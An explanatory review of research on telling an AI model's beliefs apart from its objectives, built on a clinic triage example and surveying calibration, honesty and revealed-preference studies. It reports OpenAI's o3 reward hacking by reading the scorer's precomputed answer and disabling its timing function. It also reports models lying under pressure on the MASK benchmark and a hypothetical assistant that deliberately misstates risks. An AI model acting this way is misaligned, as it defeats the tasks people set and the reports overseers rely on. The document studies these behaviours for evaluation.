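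The condition applies to a broad class of agents, including those that choose partly at random or prefer to stay close to a default, but it assumes that the value of an action depends only on the action and the patient's true state of health. An assistant that underestimates smokers' risk and also gives their illnesses less weight could violate the condition even if it reports its beliefs honestly, because among patients with the same stated risk, smokers would be ill more often and flagged less often.

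A model that states random numbers and acts at random would meet the first condition, so Yamin and colleagues add a second. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards the actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. For the triage assistant, the share of patients it flags must not fall as the stated probability rises. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are all that anyone can test from the outside without assumptions about the model's objective. If both hold, some nearly rational agent that held the stated beliefs could have produced the same record.

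But that agent may have a different objective from the model. Suppose the assistant has the odds right and a ratio of 2, but always states half the odds. It still estimates the same real risk for patients with the same stated risk, and it still flags more of them as the stated risk rises. It therefore passes both tests and looks the same as an assistant that believes the halved odds and has a ratio of 4. The tests can show that a stated belief leaves something out, but not that its scale is right. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting.

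### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease from hospital records, diabetes from a health survey, and fever and colic in children from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. Each task had 200 cases. For each case, a model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

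They first estimated conditional mutual information, which measures how much the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome once the stated probability is known. It should be zero for a valid report, but it was above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task, both before and after they recalibrated the stated probabilities.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained a statistical model to predict each patient's condition, first from the stated probability alone and then from both the probability and the action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared prediction error.

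| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18% | 10% | 22% | 15% |
| Colic | 6% | 7% | −3% | 11% |
| Fever | 0% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Diabetes | 0% | 1% | 0% | about 30% |
| Average | 6% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The averages hide differences between conditions. DeepSeek-R1's stated probabilities left out a good deal about heart disease but almost nothing about the other conditions, so a clinic can't rely on a validity check from a different task.

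Some of the information may be missing because the model's reports are noisy, rather than because it failed to report something it knew. When the models estimated the same case repeatedly, their answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If the assistant's belief stays at 30% but it says 20% in one conversation and 40% in the next, its decision in a third conversation will add information, just as a second reading from an unreliable thermometer would. Averaging several reports should reduce the noise.

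The second condition held up better. Choices clearly moved with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and the results for another 6 were compatible with choices that sometimes didn't change when the probability did. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether changing the request changed the stated probability. They told the models they would be scored by squared error, which should make no difference to a model that already reports its belief. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the answers changed by about as much as they did between repeats of the original question. Llama's changed by about 22 points, more than twice its usual variation.

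Another check uses the law of iterated expectation, under which an overall probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities in each subgroup. Suppose the chart doesn't record whether the patient smokes. If the assistant puts the chance that the patient smokes at 25%, and the risk of illness at 60% for a smoker and 20% for a non-smoker, its overall estimate should be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. The models' estimates usually violated this law by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently the best.

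A report can fail this check and still be honest, because an agent can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs. The check would also miss the assistant that halves the odds. If that assistant halves the odds in each subgroup too, the weighted average of its subgroup estimates is 19%, while its overall estimate is 18%. That gap is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between answers.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

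When answers are this noisy, it is risky to treat any single answer as the model's belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead infer a hidden degree of belief, z, from many answers about the same case. On their account, it is useful to say that a model holds a belief if z, inferred from some of its answers, predicts the others.

They assume that the answers are independent of one another once z is fixed, so z has to account for everything the answers have in common. Stated probabilities scatter around z, and each yes-or-no decision follows:

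log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The slope β is positive and measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes. The switch comes where the log-odds of z equal −α/β. For the triage assistant, α/β is the logarithm of the cost ratio, so this statistical model can estimate the belief and the ratio separately, whereas the flags alone give only their product. It does this by assuming that stated probabilities equal the belief on average. If an assistant always stated half the odds it believed, the estimated ratio would again be wrong.

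Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models on 500 cases in each of three settings:

- **Kidney disease.** The model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and decided whether to screen for chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** The model read the transcript of a game in which players with secret roles try to expose the werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one.
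- **Forecasting.** The model read the materials from a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions had the higher average outcome.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in different formats. One asked only for a decision, and the other twelve specified how to decide, using a probability threshold, the payoffs of a bet, or a ratio for how much worse one type of error was than the other. These ratios were 2, 4, 9 and 19, so one prompt asked models to screen patients using the triage clinic's own ratio of 4.

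For the most capable models, the inferred belief correctly ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of held-out answers, where guessing would get 50%. It explained 60% to 90% of the variation in those answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the method also worked on a type of instruction and a setting that it hadn't been fitted to, which makes it less likely that the formula was just flexible enough to fit whatever the models did.

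A clinic may not need sixteen prompts, because in the best models the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary. The inferred beliefs also nearly passed the test of extra information, since the most capable models' decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond those beliefs.

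The experiment also compared the thresholds at which models switched answers with those their instructions implied. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder plotted, came closest to following its instructions. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording and were often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet. If such a model refuses a bet at odds that its stated probability would justify, it may still have a stable belief but convert it poorly into one of the two answers.

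These experiments also show that asking in a separate conversation may not recover the probability the model acted on. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each chain of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from which chain the model had just written. A fresh copy of the triage assistant might therefore give 30% even though the copy that left the patient unflagged had lowered its estimate to 18% while reasoning. The clinic can deal with this by saving the original reasoning up to the decision and continuing from it twice, once to ask for the probability and once to let the model decide.

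### Stating a belief under pressure

In the tests described so far, models had no obvious reason to misstate their beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives them one. It defines inaccuracy as believing something false, and lying as stating something that differs from one's belief in order to make someone else accept it. MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs. Many other honesty tests compare the statements with the truth, so a model that knows more facts looks more honest.

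The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable claim such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The model answers a neutral prompt for the fact three times, and for yes-or-no claims it also answers two indirect questions. A second prompt pressures it to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press statement in which the truth would be embarrassing. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers disagree, the model counts as having no belief about that fact. Evasive answers under pressure don't count as lies.

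In early 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that ten widely used models lied at rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). To check the benchmark's verdicts, the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies matched the verdicts 84% of the time.

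A clinic could make the same comparison by asking the assistant for a patient's risk neutrally, and then again after a manager mentions that the ward is full and that they hope the patient can wait. If both answers are 18%, a false belief is the more likely explanation. If the first is 30% and the second is 18%, ignorance doesn't explain the second answer, unless the assistant treated the manager's remark as evidence about the patient.

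A model can lie on MASK without being misaligned as defined here. If it writes a misleading press statement because a user asked for one, it may be serving that user's objective. The benchmark helps rule out ignorance as the reason for a false statement, but an investigator still has to ask whose objective the statement served.

### Asking whether the model knew what the user wanted

A model may also not know what its user wants, and an investigator can ask about that too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on programming and research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes engaged in reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. When asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned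 it. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to measure the program's running time.

After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks where it had hacked, o3 reliably said its actions were in line with what the user wanted. These answers suggest that o3 had a different objective from the user's on the first task but didn't know what the user wanted on the others, even though its behaviour looked much the same. They also show that o3 didn't simply say no whenever someone questioned its work.

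The ten answers all concern one plan, so they show that o3's judgement of that plan was stable, but they don't show how often it hacks knowingly. They also came after the plan, and a model may recognise a problem when asked about it without having taken it into account earlier. An investigator could test this by asking about the user's intention before the model starts work.

METR ran a similar test on a different task, adding instructions to the prompt and running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences. Simple ignorance of the user's wishes is therefore a poor explanation for the hacking on that task, although METR notes that the scenario was still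 contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

False beliefs about the world can also be part of reward hacking. On another task, models often assumed that test answers were available and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because the behavior looked learned in training. A model that does this may be both misinformed about its situation and misaligned with its user.

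### Uncertain labels and shifting beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question how far anyone can trust such readings of a model's mind. They ask whether a detector could catch strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough of them.

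Their main reason is the deadlock between beliefs and objectives. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or escape, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its objectives and its beliefs. In a plain conversation, its actions and statements are also both text, so when two statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one reflects what it believes.

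Role-play makes answers even harder to label. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but added stage directions about its posture and voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones called most of MASK implausible, though the question itself may have prompted their suspicion. In this example's category, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompt supplies the facts and MASK asks no neutral question. It assumes that the model believes what the prompt says.

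A prompt may also change what a model believes, so that its two answers differ without either being a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. Telling it only to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. Models playing MASK characters usually identified themselves as Gemini again as soon as someone told them to stop role-playing. MASK's designers tried to avoid prompts that present new evidence, but these results suggest that a prompt can change a model's beliefs without presenting evidence.

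Even a deliberate falsehood may not be an attempt to deceive. In one test, a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon asked a multiple-choice question and demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was trying to refuse while still obeying the instruction about format. A model can also say something false out of trained reflex. For example, a model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to make her believe anything in particular.

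Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems and found each incomplete. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which makes labelling easy, but a future model might deceive without writing anything down. Researchers can train a model on invented documents to give it a known false belief, but then they have to check whether it holds that belief, which is the original problem.

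These objections are much weaker against beliefs elicited without pressure. On Smith and colleagues' own account, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour, which is what Smolin and Wilder measured. A clinic that wants to know why its assistant misses patients can check over hundreds of charts whether the risks the assistant states predict which patients it flags, without labelling any single answer as deceptive. But the clinic has to ask in the same context in which the assistant decides, and assume that the assistant isn't slanting its answers.

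The objections make MASK's lie rates considerably weaker evidence of intent. The rates still measure how often a model's statements change under pressure, but the model could be lying, playing a role or believing the prompt. Repeating the question isn't enough to tell these apart, because a model that is keeping up a lie will give the same answer again.

A model's actions can provide better evidence than its answers, which is why Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying reward hacking. When o3's program disabled the function that the scorer used for timing, that step made sense only if an accurate measurement would have hurt its score. An investigator can cite the step as evidence of what o3 believed about the scorer without relying on o3's answers.

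## Estimating the objective once beliefs are measured

Once an investigator has measured an assistant's beliefs, they can estimate its revealed objective, the objective that best explains its choices given those beliefs. For example, if an assistant starts flagging patients at a stated risk of 33%, its flags imply a cost ratio of 2, meaning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If it starts at 20%, the implied ratio is 4. Yamin, Tang and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* and tried it on medical diagnosis.

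As in their test of stated beliefs, they ask a model for a probability in one conversation and, in another, whether to diagnose, rule out or defer. After repeating this for many patients, they estimate which penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral best explain the decisions.

### From probabilities and choices to costs

A language model's decisions rarely follow one threshold exactly, so the method has to allow for noise. It uses the multinomial logit, a standard economic model in which an agent usually, but not always, picks the option with the lowest expected cost:

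probability of choosing a = exp(−L(a)/β) / sum over all options b of exp(−L(b)/β)

L(a) is the expected loss of option a, calculated from the model's stated probability. β is the amount of noise in the agent's choices. When β is close to zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the lowest expected loss, and when β is very large, it chooses almost at random.

The assistant that has the odds right and counts a missed illness as 2 and a false alarm as 1 has an expected loss of 0.7 if it flags the patient with a 30% risk and 0.6 if it doesn't. With β at 0.1, it flags this patient 27% of the time. It flags a patient with a 60% risk almost every time, because flagging then has the lower expected loss and the gap is eight times as large.

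If both costs double, to 4 and 2, and β doubles to 0.2, every term in the formula stays the same, so the assistant makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Choices therefore can't reveal the absolute size of the costs. Yamin and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting β to 1, which would give this assistant fitted costs of 20 and 10. The size of these numbers reflects how consistently the assistant chooses, so only their ratio, 2, describes its objective.

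Deferral adds a second ratio to estimate. Suppose the assistant can also pass a chart to a nurse, and it assigns a penalty of 4 to a missed illness, 1 to a false alarm and 0.3 to a deferral. If p is the risk of illness, deferring has the lowest expected penalty when 0.3 is less than both 1 − p and 4 × p, which is when the risk is between 7.5% and 70%. The investigator can calculate the penalty for deferral relative to a false alarm from the upper switching point (1 − 0.7 = 0.3), and then the penalty for a missed illness from the lower one (0.3/0.075 = 4). If the assistant defers on every chart, neither switching point appears in the record, and the investigator learns only that the penalty for deferral is small compared with the penalties for both errors.

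### How much each repair would save

The fitted costs let an investigator estimate what would happen if someone corrected the model's beliefs or its objective. Yamin and colleagues simulate an agent that always takes the cheapest option given the model's stated probabilities and fitted costs. They then replace the stated probabilities with the true ones while keeping the fitted costs, and see how much the loss falls. Separately, they keep the stated probabilities and replace the fitted costs with the user's. They always count the loss in the user's costs:

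predicted reduction = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

Suppose an assistant makes both errors from the running example, halving the odds of illness and using a ratio of 2. It then compares 2 × o/2, which equals the true odds o, with 1, so it flags only patients whose risk is at least 50%. The table gives the expected loss at the clinic's ratio of 4.

| True risk | Both wrong | Beliefs corrected | Ratio corrected | Both corrected |
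|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Correcting either the beliefs or the ratio alone reduces the loss by 1.0, or 23%. Correcting both reduces it by only 1.5, because either correction is enough to get the 40% patient flagged and the second adds nothing for that patient. The 30% patient is flagged only when both are corrected.

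The order of correction therefore determines which error seems worse. If the clinic corrects the beliefs first, they account for 1.0 of the saving and the ratio for 0.5. If it corrects the ratio first, the figures swap. The clinic could average the two orders and assign 0.75 to each error, but that split is a convention, not a finding about the assistant. Yamin and colleagues measure both replacements from the same starting point, which is the right comparison for someone choosing a single repair but doesn't divide the saving between the two errors.

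Correcting one error can do harm if another error was offsetting it. An assistant that halves the odds and uses a ratio of 8 for a missed illness flags exactly the patients the clinic wants flagged, because its two errors cancel. If the clinic told it to use a ratio of 4 but it still halved the odds, the loss would rise from 2.9 to 3.4.

### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues used the same four conditions and the same models as in their test of stated beliefs. Newer models have since superseded these. For heart disease and diabetes, they took the true probabilities from the frequency of illness in groups of at least 300 similar patients. For fever and colic, they used the clinicians' probability models.

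They also asked the models directly for their loss functions, once for each condition in general and once for individual patients. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the option with the lowest loss under each function.

| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 90% |
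| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 99% |

The fitted error weights matched 61% to 82% of ordinary decisions, while the self-reported weights matched 24% to 60%. The models usually reported that a missed case was worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

This comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the same decisions used in the comparison. But for Llama, the fitted costs did worse than the per-patient self-reports on three of the four conditions. On heart disease, the fitted costs matched 50% of decisions and the self-reports matched 68%. This can happen because the fitting procedure maximises the probability of the whole record rather than the number of matches.

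High scores can also be less impressive than they look. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs on 99% of diabetes cases and its self-reported costs on none. Some models deferred on almost every case in some tasks, which made them easy to predict there. The score doesn't subtract the accuracy an investigator would get by always guessing the model's most common answer.

The self-reports may be sensible opinions about medicine rather than failed attempts by the models to describe their own behaviour, because the prompt asked what the relative costs of the errors "should be". A doctor might likewise say that a missed case should count ten times as much as a false alarm, while knowing that tired doctors don't act that way.

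Yamin and colleagues then told the models which costs to use and fitted the costs again. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones. GPT-5 with high reasoning most often ended up close to the target, though its ratios moved the wrong way in about an eighth of settings. Llama tended to overshoot, and DeepSeek-R1 moved the wrong way most often.

### A correction to beliefs that changed the costs

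If the method separates beliefs from objectives correctly, it should predict how much correcting either one will help. Yamin and colleagues compared its predictions with the reductions in loss that prompting achieved across the models, conditions and stated costs.

For prompts that stated the user's costs, predicted and realised reductions had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the prediction used the costs fitted after prompting, so most of the shortfall came from models not fully adopting the costs they were given. The second figure shows that a new set of costs, with the old beliefs, describes the models' decisions well, but it isn't a forecast because the costs were fitted to those same decisions.

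For prompts that supplied the true probability, the correlation between the predicted and actual gains from correcting a model's beliefs was −0.26. It was negative because supplying the probability also changed the penalties implied by the models' decisions. Models deferred less, as if deferral had become worse relative to a wrong diagnosis. With penalties fitted after this change, the correlation was 0.75.

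The same shift happened when the prompt supplied the model's own earlier estimate, which contained no new information about the patient. So at least part of the effect came from having a number in the prompt. The prompt's wording may explain some of this effect. It asked, "Can you make a decision", and a "no" counted as a deferral. A model may be more likely to answer yes when it has a probability to work from, even if it weighs the errors as before. The fitted cost of deferral would then partly measure how the model interpreted the question.

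This side effect could lead the clinic to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the clinic takes the assistant that halves the odds and tells it that a patient's risk is 30%. With its ratio of 4, the assistant should then flag the patient. But if seeing a probability also makes it act on a ratio of 2, it will still leave the patient unflagged, and the clinic may conclude that the assistant's objective was wrong all along.

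Stating costs can also change a model's beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues asked six small models for probabilities on cases from 20 datasets, covering subjects from finance to equipment failure. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence along with the costs of each error, and asked for a probability and a decision. With plain prompting, the probabilities shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would produce. An agent that kept its beliefs separate from the costs would have reported the same probabilities both times.

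### Errors in the measured beliefs

The whole method depends on the stated probabilities, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues checked how sensitive their results were to errors in them:

- **Random noise.** They added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% of their value on average. The fitted cost ratios for ordinary decisions changed by at most 2.5%.
- **Repeated answers.** They asked for each probability five times and used the average. The ratios changed by less than 2%.
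- **A different prompt.** They mentioned the costs when asking for the probability. The fitted ratios were similar for most models, but noticeably different for Llama.

The second check is more convincing than the first. The added noise had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while the models' answers to a repeated question typically differed by 9 to 11 points.

None of these checks can detect a bias that all the prompts share. If an assistant acts on a ratio of k but always reports the odds it believes multiplied by r, the investigator will fit a ratio of k/r. An assistant with a ratio of 2 that always reports half the odds it believes will therefore seem to share the clinic's ratio of 4. Averaging five reports doesn't help, because all five are too low by the same factor. Comparing the reports with outcomes shows that the reported risks are too low, but not whether the assistant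 believes them.

In a later study of emergency triage, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues fitted cost ratios for 18 configurations of newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single ratio usually matched 80% to 100% of a model's decisions. This is higher than in the earlier study, but the models were choosing between two options instead of three.

By this measure, every configuration, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary referrals when the prompt didn't mention costs. Yet the same paper attributes much of that service's failure to a preference against over-referral. The service may have behaved differently from the model. But a model can also appear cautious relative to the probabilities it states and still miss emergencies because those probabilities are too low. Its beliefs would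 then at least partly explain the failure. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found that most of the models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the risks they stated didn't match how often patients needed emergency care.

They suggest a repair that doesn't require the hospital to settle this. Clinicians review a sample of local cases, and the hospital picks the threshold on the model's stated probabilities that gives the lowest loss at the hospital's own cost ratio. For the assistant that halves the odds, the best threshold would be about 11%, because it reports 11% for patients whose true risk is 20%. The hospital could also put the equivalent ratio, 8, in the prompt. The models they tested varied in how well they followed such prompts. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range, while Claude models adjusted in the right direction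 but not far enough.

### Training models to apply stated costs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tried to make small models keep their beliefs and costs separate by training them on example answers. Each example combined the probability the model had given before it saw any costs with the decision that followed from that probability and the stated costs. The examples never included the true outcome.

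When the researchers trained the models to give short answers, the excess shift in probabilities fell from 16–24 points to 2–12 points. Decisions also improved, including on subjects that weren't in the training data. The models had more difficulty learning to recognise costs in an unfamiliar form. The researchers described the same decision in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or accepting a certain payment. When they left a whole type of description out of training, 16% to 43% of decisions on that type still contradicted the model's stated probability.

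Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on the types of description they had trained on. After training, the three models that had already been fairly coherent when reasoning this way misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. On new types of description, however, two of those three did worse than before training.

This training makes a model's decisions agree with its beliefs, whether or not the beliefs are accurate. If the clinic gave this training to the assistant that halves the odds, the assistant would learn to keep reporting 18% for the 30% patient and to apply the clinic's ratio to that figure, so it would still leave the patient unflagged. The training would make the failure easier to diagnose, because a false belief would be the most likely remaining explanation. It wouldn't show which ratio the assistant uses when nobody states one.

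### Comparing fitted weights without measuring beliefs

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) also infer objectives from choices, but they compare a model's fitted objective with humans' and don't ask for beliefs. They used survey data on how 4,307 Americans divided a day among work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and everything else. They gave five language models each person's age, sex, race, education and income, and asked them to allocate the day's 1,440 minutes as that person would. They then fitted weights to the human and model answers to show how each of these characteristics, and marital status, changed the value of each activity.

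Claude 3.7 came closest to the human weights overall, and Qwen-2.5 was furthest away. Some differences were specific to one group. Married people spent less time on work than the model's other terms would predict, with a weight of −0.236, while GPT-4o gave them a weight of 0.046. (The numbers need some caution. The paper sets the weights for "everything else" to zero, but in the formula it prints, this would mean that nobody spends any time on those activities.)

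Qi and colleagues describe such gaps as misalignment, but a gap could also come from ignorance. A model acting as a 45-year-old woman with a certain income is partly guessing how such women live. Its objective may be to represent her faithfully, but its beliefs about her day may be false. It may also have lacked information, because the prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention whether the person is married. The prompt also told the models to maximise happiness, whereas the survey recorded what people did, including work they may have had little choice about.

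One of the paper's experiments supports ignorance as the explanation. Qi and colleagues gave two models passages from research on how different groups use their time. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity to the human weights rose from 0.28 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of weights. If GPT-4o's objective had been the whole problem, new facts wouldn't have helped so much, unless it inferred from the passages what answer the researchers wanted. For DeepSeek-V3, the similarity fell from 0.70 to about zero, so the passages may have distorted beliefs that were already accurate.

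### Stated and revealed preferences

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles models endorse with the choices they make in specific situations. For example, they asked a model whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then asked it to fill in "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer. Small changes in the situation often reversed the choice.

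This kind of gap can have causes other than the model's objective. A model that picks "she" for the nurse may be predicting which word is more common. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner, and in the matching situation the model was asked which of two people it liked. A model can believe that most people care more about looks and, without contradicting itself, prefer money or play a character who does.

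The measured gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions and those answers were excluded. Allowing the same answers in the dilemmas pushed many models' correlations to zero or below, because few clear choices remained. Forced choices can therefore make indifference look like a preference, and an investigator who infers an objective from them may be describing one the model barely has.

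In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that Gu and colleagues' dilemmas are hypothetical, so the answers don't reveal preferences in the economic sense. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to begin the chosen one. The models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They also chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative.

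Having to do the task gives the choice real consequences, but beliefs can still explain it. A model may choose the shorter sorting task because it expects to make mistakes in a long one. Asking the model how likely it was to complete each version correctly would help distinguish that expectation from a dislike of tedium.

### Whether a fitted objective carries over

An investigator usually fits an objective in a test and wants to use it to explain a failure somewhere else. If the objective predicts answers to new questions of the same kind, that is only weak evidence that it will explain the failure. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that utilities fitted to some of the choices seven models made between pairs of outcomes predicted 94% of their other such choices, but it also reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour.

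*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether models' answers to questions predict their actions. The researchers fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict what the models would do in the last round of several games. They chose the last round because a player then has no later moves to plan for, so differences in foresight can't explain a wrong prediction. The predictions still differed from what the models did, most consistently in how much money a model earned for itself. The errors in predicting the partner's earnings and the effect on the environment varied with the game and the model.

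A model's setting can also affect its preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models ranked countries differently depending on their deployment context. Preferences may also vary with how long a model thinks. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to choices a model makes in a single token, the unit of text it produces at each step, and describes these choices as fast and associative. An objective fitted to such choices may not describe a model that reasons for several pages before it acts.

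The clinic should therefore fit the assistant's cost ratio on charts with the same prompt, level of reasoning and type of patient as the failure it wants to explain. It can leave some of these charts out of the fit and check whether the fitted ratio predicts the assistant's decisions on them better than a guess based on how often the assistant flags patients.

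## Changing what the system knows and watching what it does

A fitted cost ratio is only as accurate as the stated probabilities used to fit it. The clinic can instead tell the assistant the patient's true risk and see whether its decision changes. The assistant that halves the odds should flag the patient once it is told that the risk is 30%. The one with a ratio of 2 already had the right risk, so it should still not flag the patient.

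This works only for patients whose true risk is between 20% and 33%, because the two assistants should agree about everyone else even after the message. A risk near 30% also allows for an assistant that only partly believes the message. If the assistant that halves the odds moves only halfway from 18% to 30%, it acts on 24% and still flags the patient. If the true risk is 22%, the same assistant starts at 12%, and moving halfway brings it only to 17%, so it doesn't flag the patient. It would then seem to have a different objective when it had only half believed the message.

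### What the message must and must not do

The inference holds if the assistant understands and believes the message, if the message changes only the assistant's belief about the risk, and if the assistant doesn't treat the message as an order.

If the assistant ignores the clinic's figure, it will keep acting on 18% and look misaligned. It may instead take the figure as a hint, reasoning that the clinic wouldn't mention this patient's risk unless it wanted the patient flagged. It would then flag the patient despite its ratio of 2, and look misinformed. The message may also lead the assistant to think that someone is checking its work. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found that supplying a probability can shift the costs that a model's decisions imply.

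A sentence that names an action can strongly influence what a language model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model while it was reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. If the model had so far given its eventual move a probability below 70%, it always switched to the named move. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. The sentence contained no new fact about the grid, but it appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so the same words from a user might have less effect. The clinic should still say "the risk is 30%" rather than "this patient needs a doctor".

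The clinic can check for several of these problems at once by copying the 30% patient's chart and stating a different risk on each copy.

| Stated risk | Halved the odds, accepts the figure, ratio of 4 | Accepts the figure, ratio of 2 | Treats any message as an order to flag | Ignores the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Don't flag | Don't flag | Flag | Don't flag |
| 25% | Flag | Don't flag | Flag | Don't flag |
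| 60% | Flag | Flag | Flag | Don't flag |

This test would still not detect a misinformed assistant that halves the odds in every figure it receives, including the clinic's. Such an assistant treats a stated 25% as 14% and a stated 60% as 43%, so it makes the same decisions as the assistant with a ratio of 2. The clinic could ask it to state the risk after giving it the message, but would then be relying on its reports again.

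### A proof about biased users

A mathematical result about people has the same structure. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer who sees only a user's choices can tell if the user misperceives the results of those choices. In their model, the user repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown success rate, and learns from the outcomes. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, drawing a random guess at each option's success rate from their current beliefs and picking the option with the highest guess.

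Some users have a fixed chance of misreading each outcome. For example, a user might recognise 75% of successes and mistake 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 0.75 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 51% of the time. An unbiased user whose option succeeds 51% of the time would see successes equally often. If the two users start with the same beliefs, their beliefs and choices will follow the same probabilities throughout. No method that uses only the choices can do better than guessing which user is biased, however long the record. The bias and the true success rate affect the choices only through the apparent success rate, much as the assistant's estimated odds and cost ratio combine into one number.

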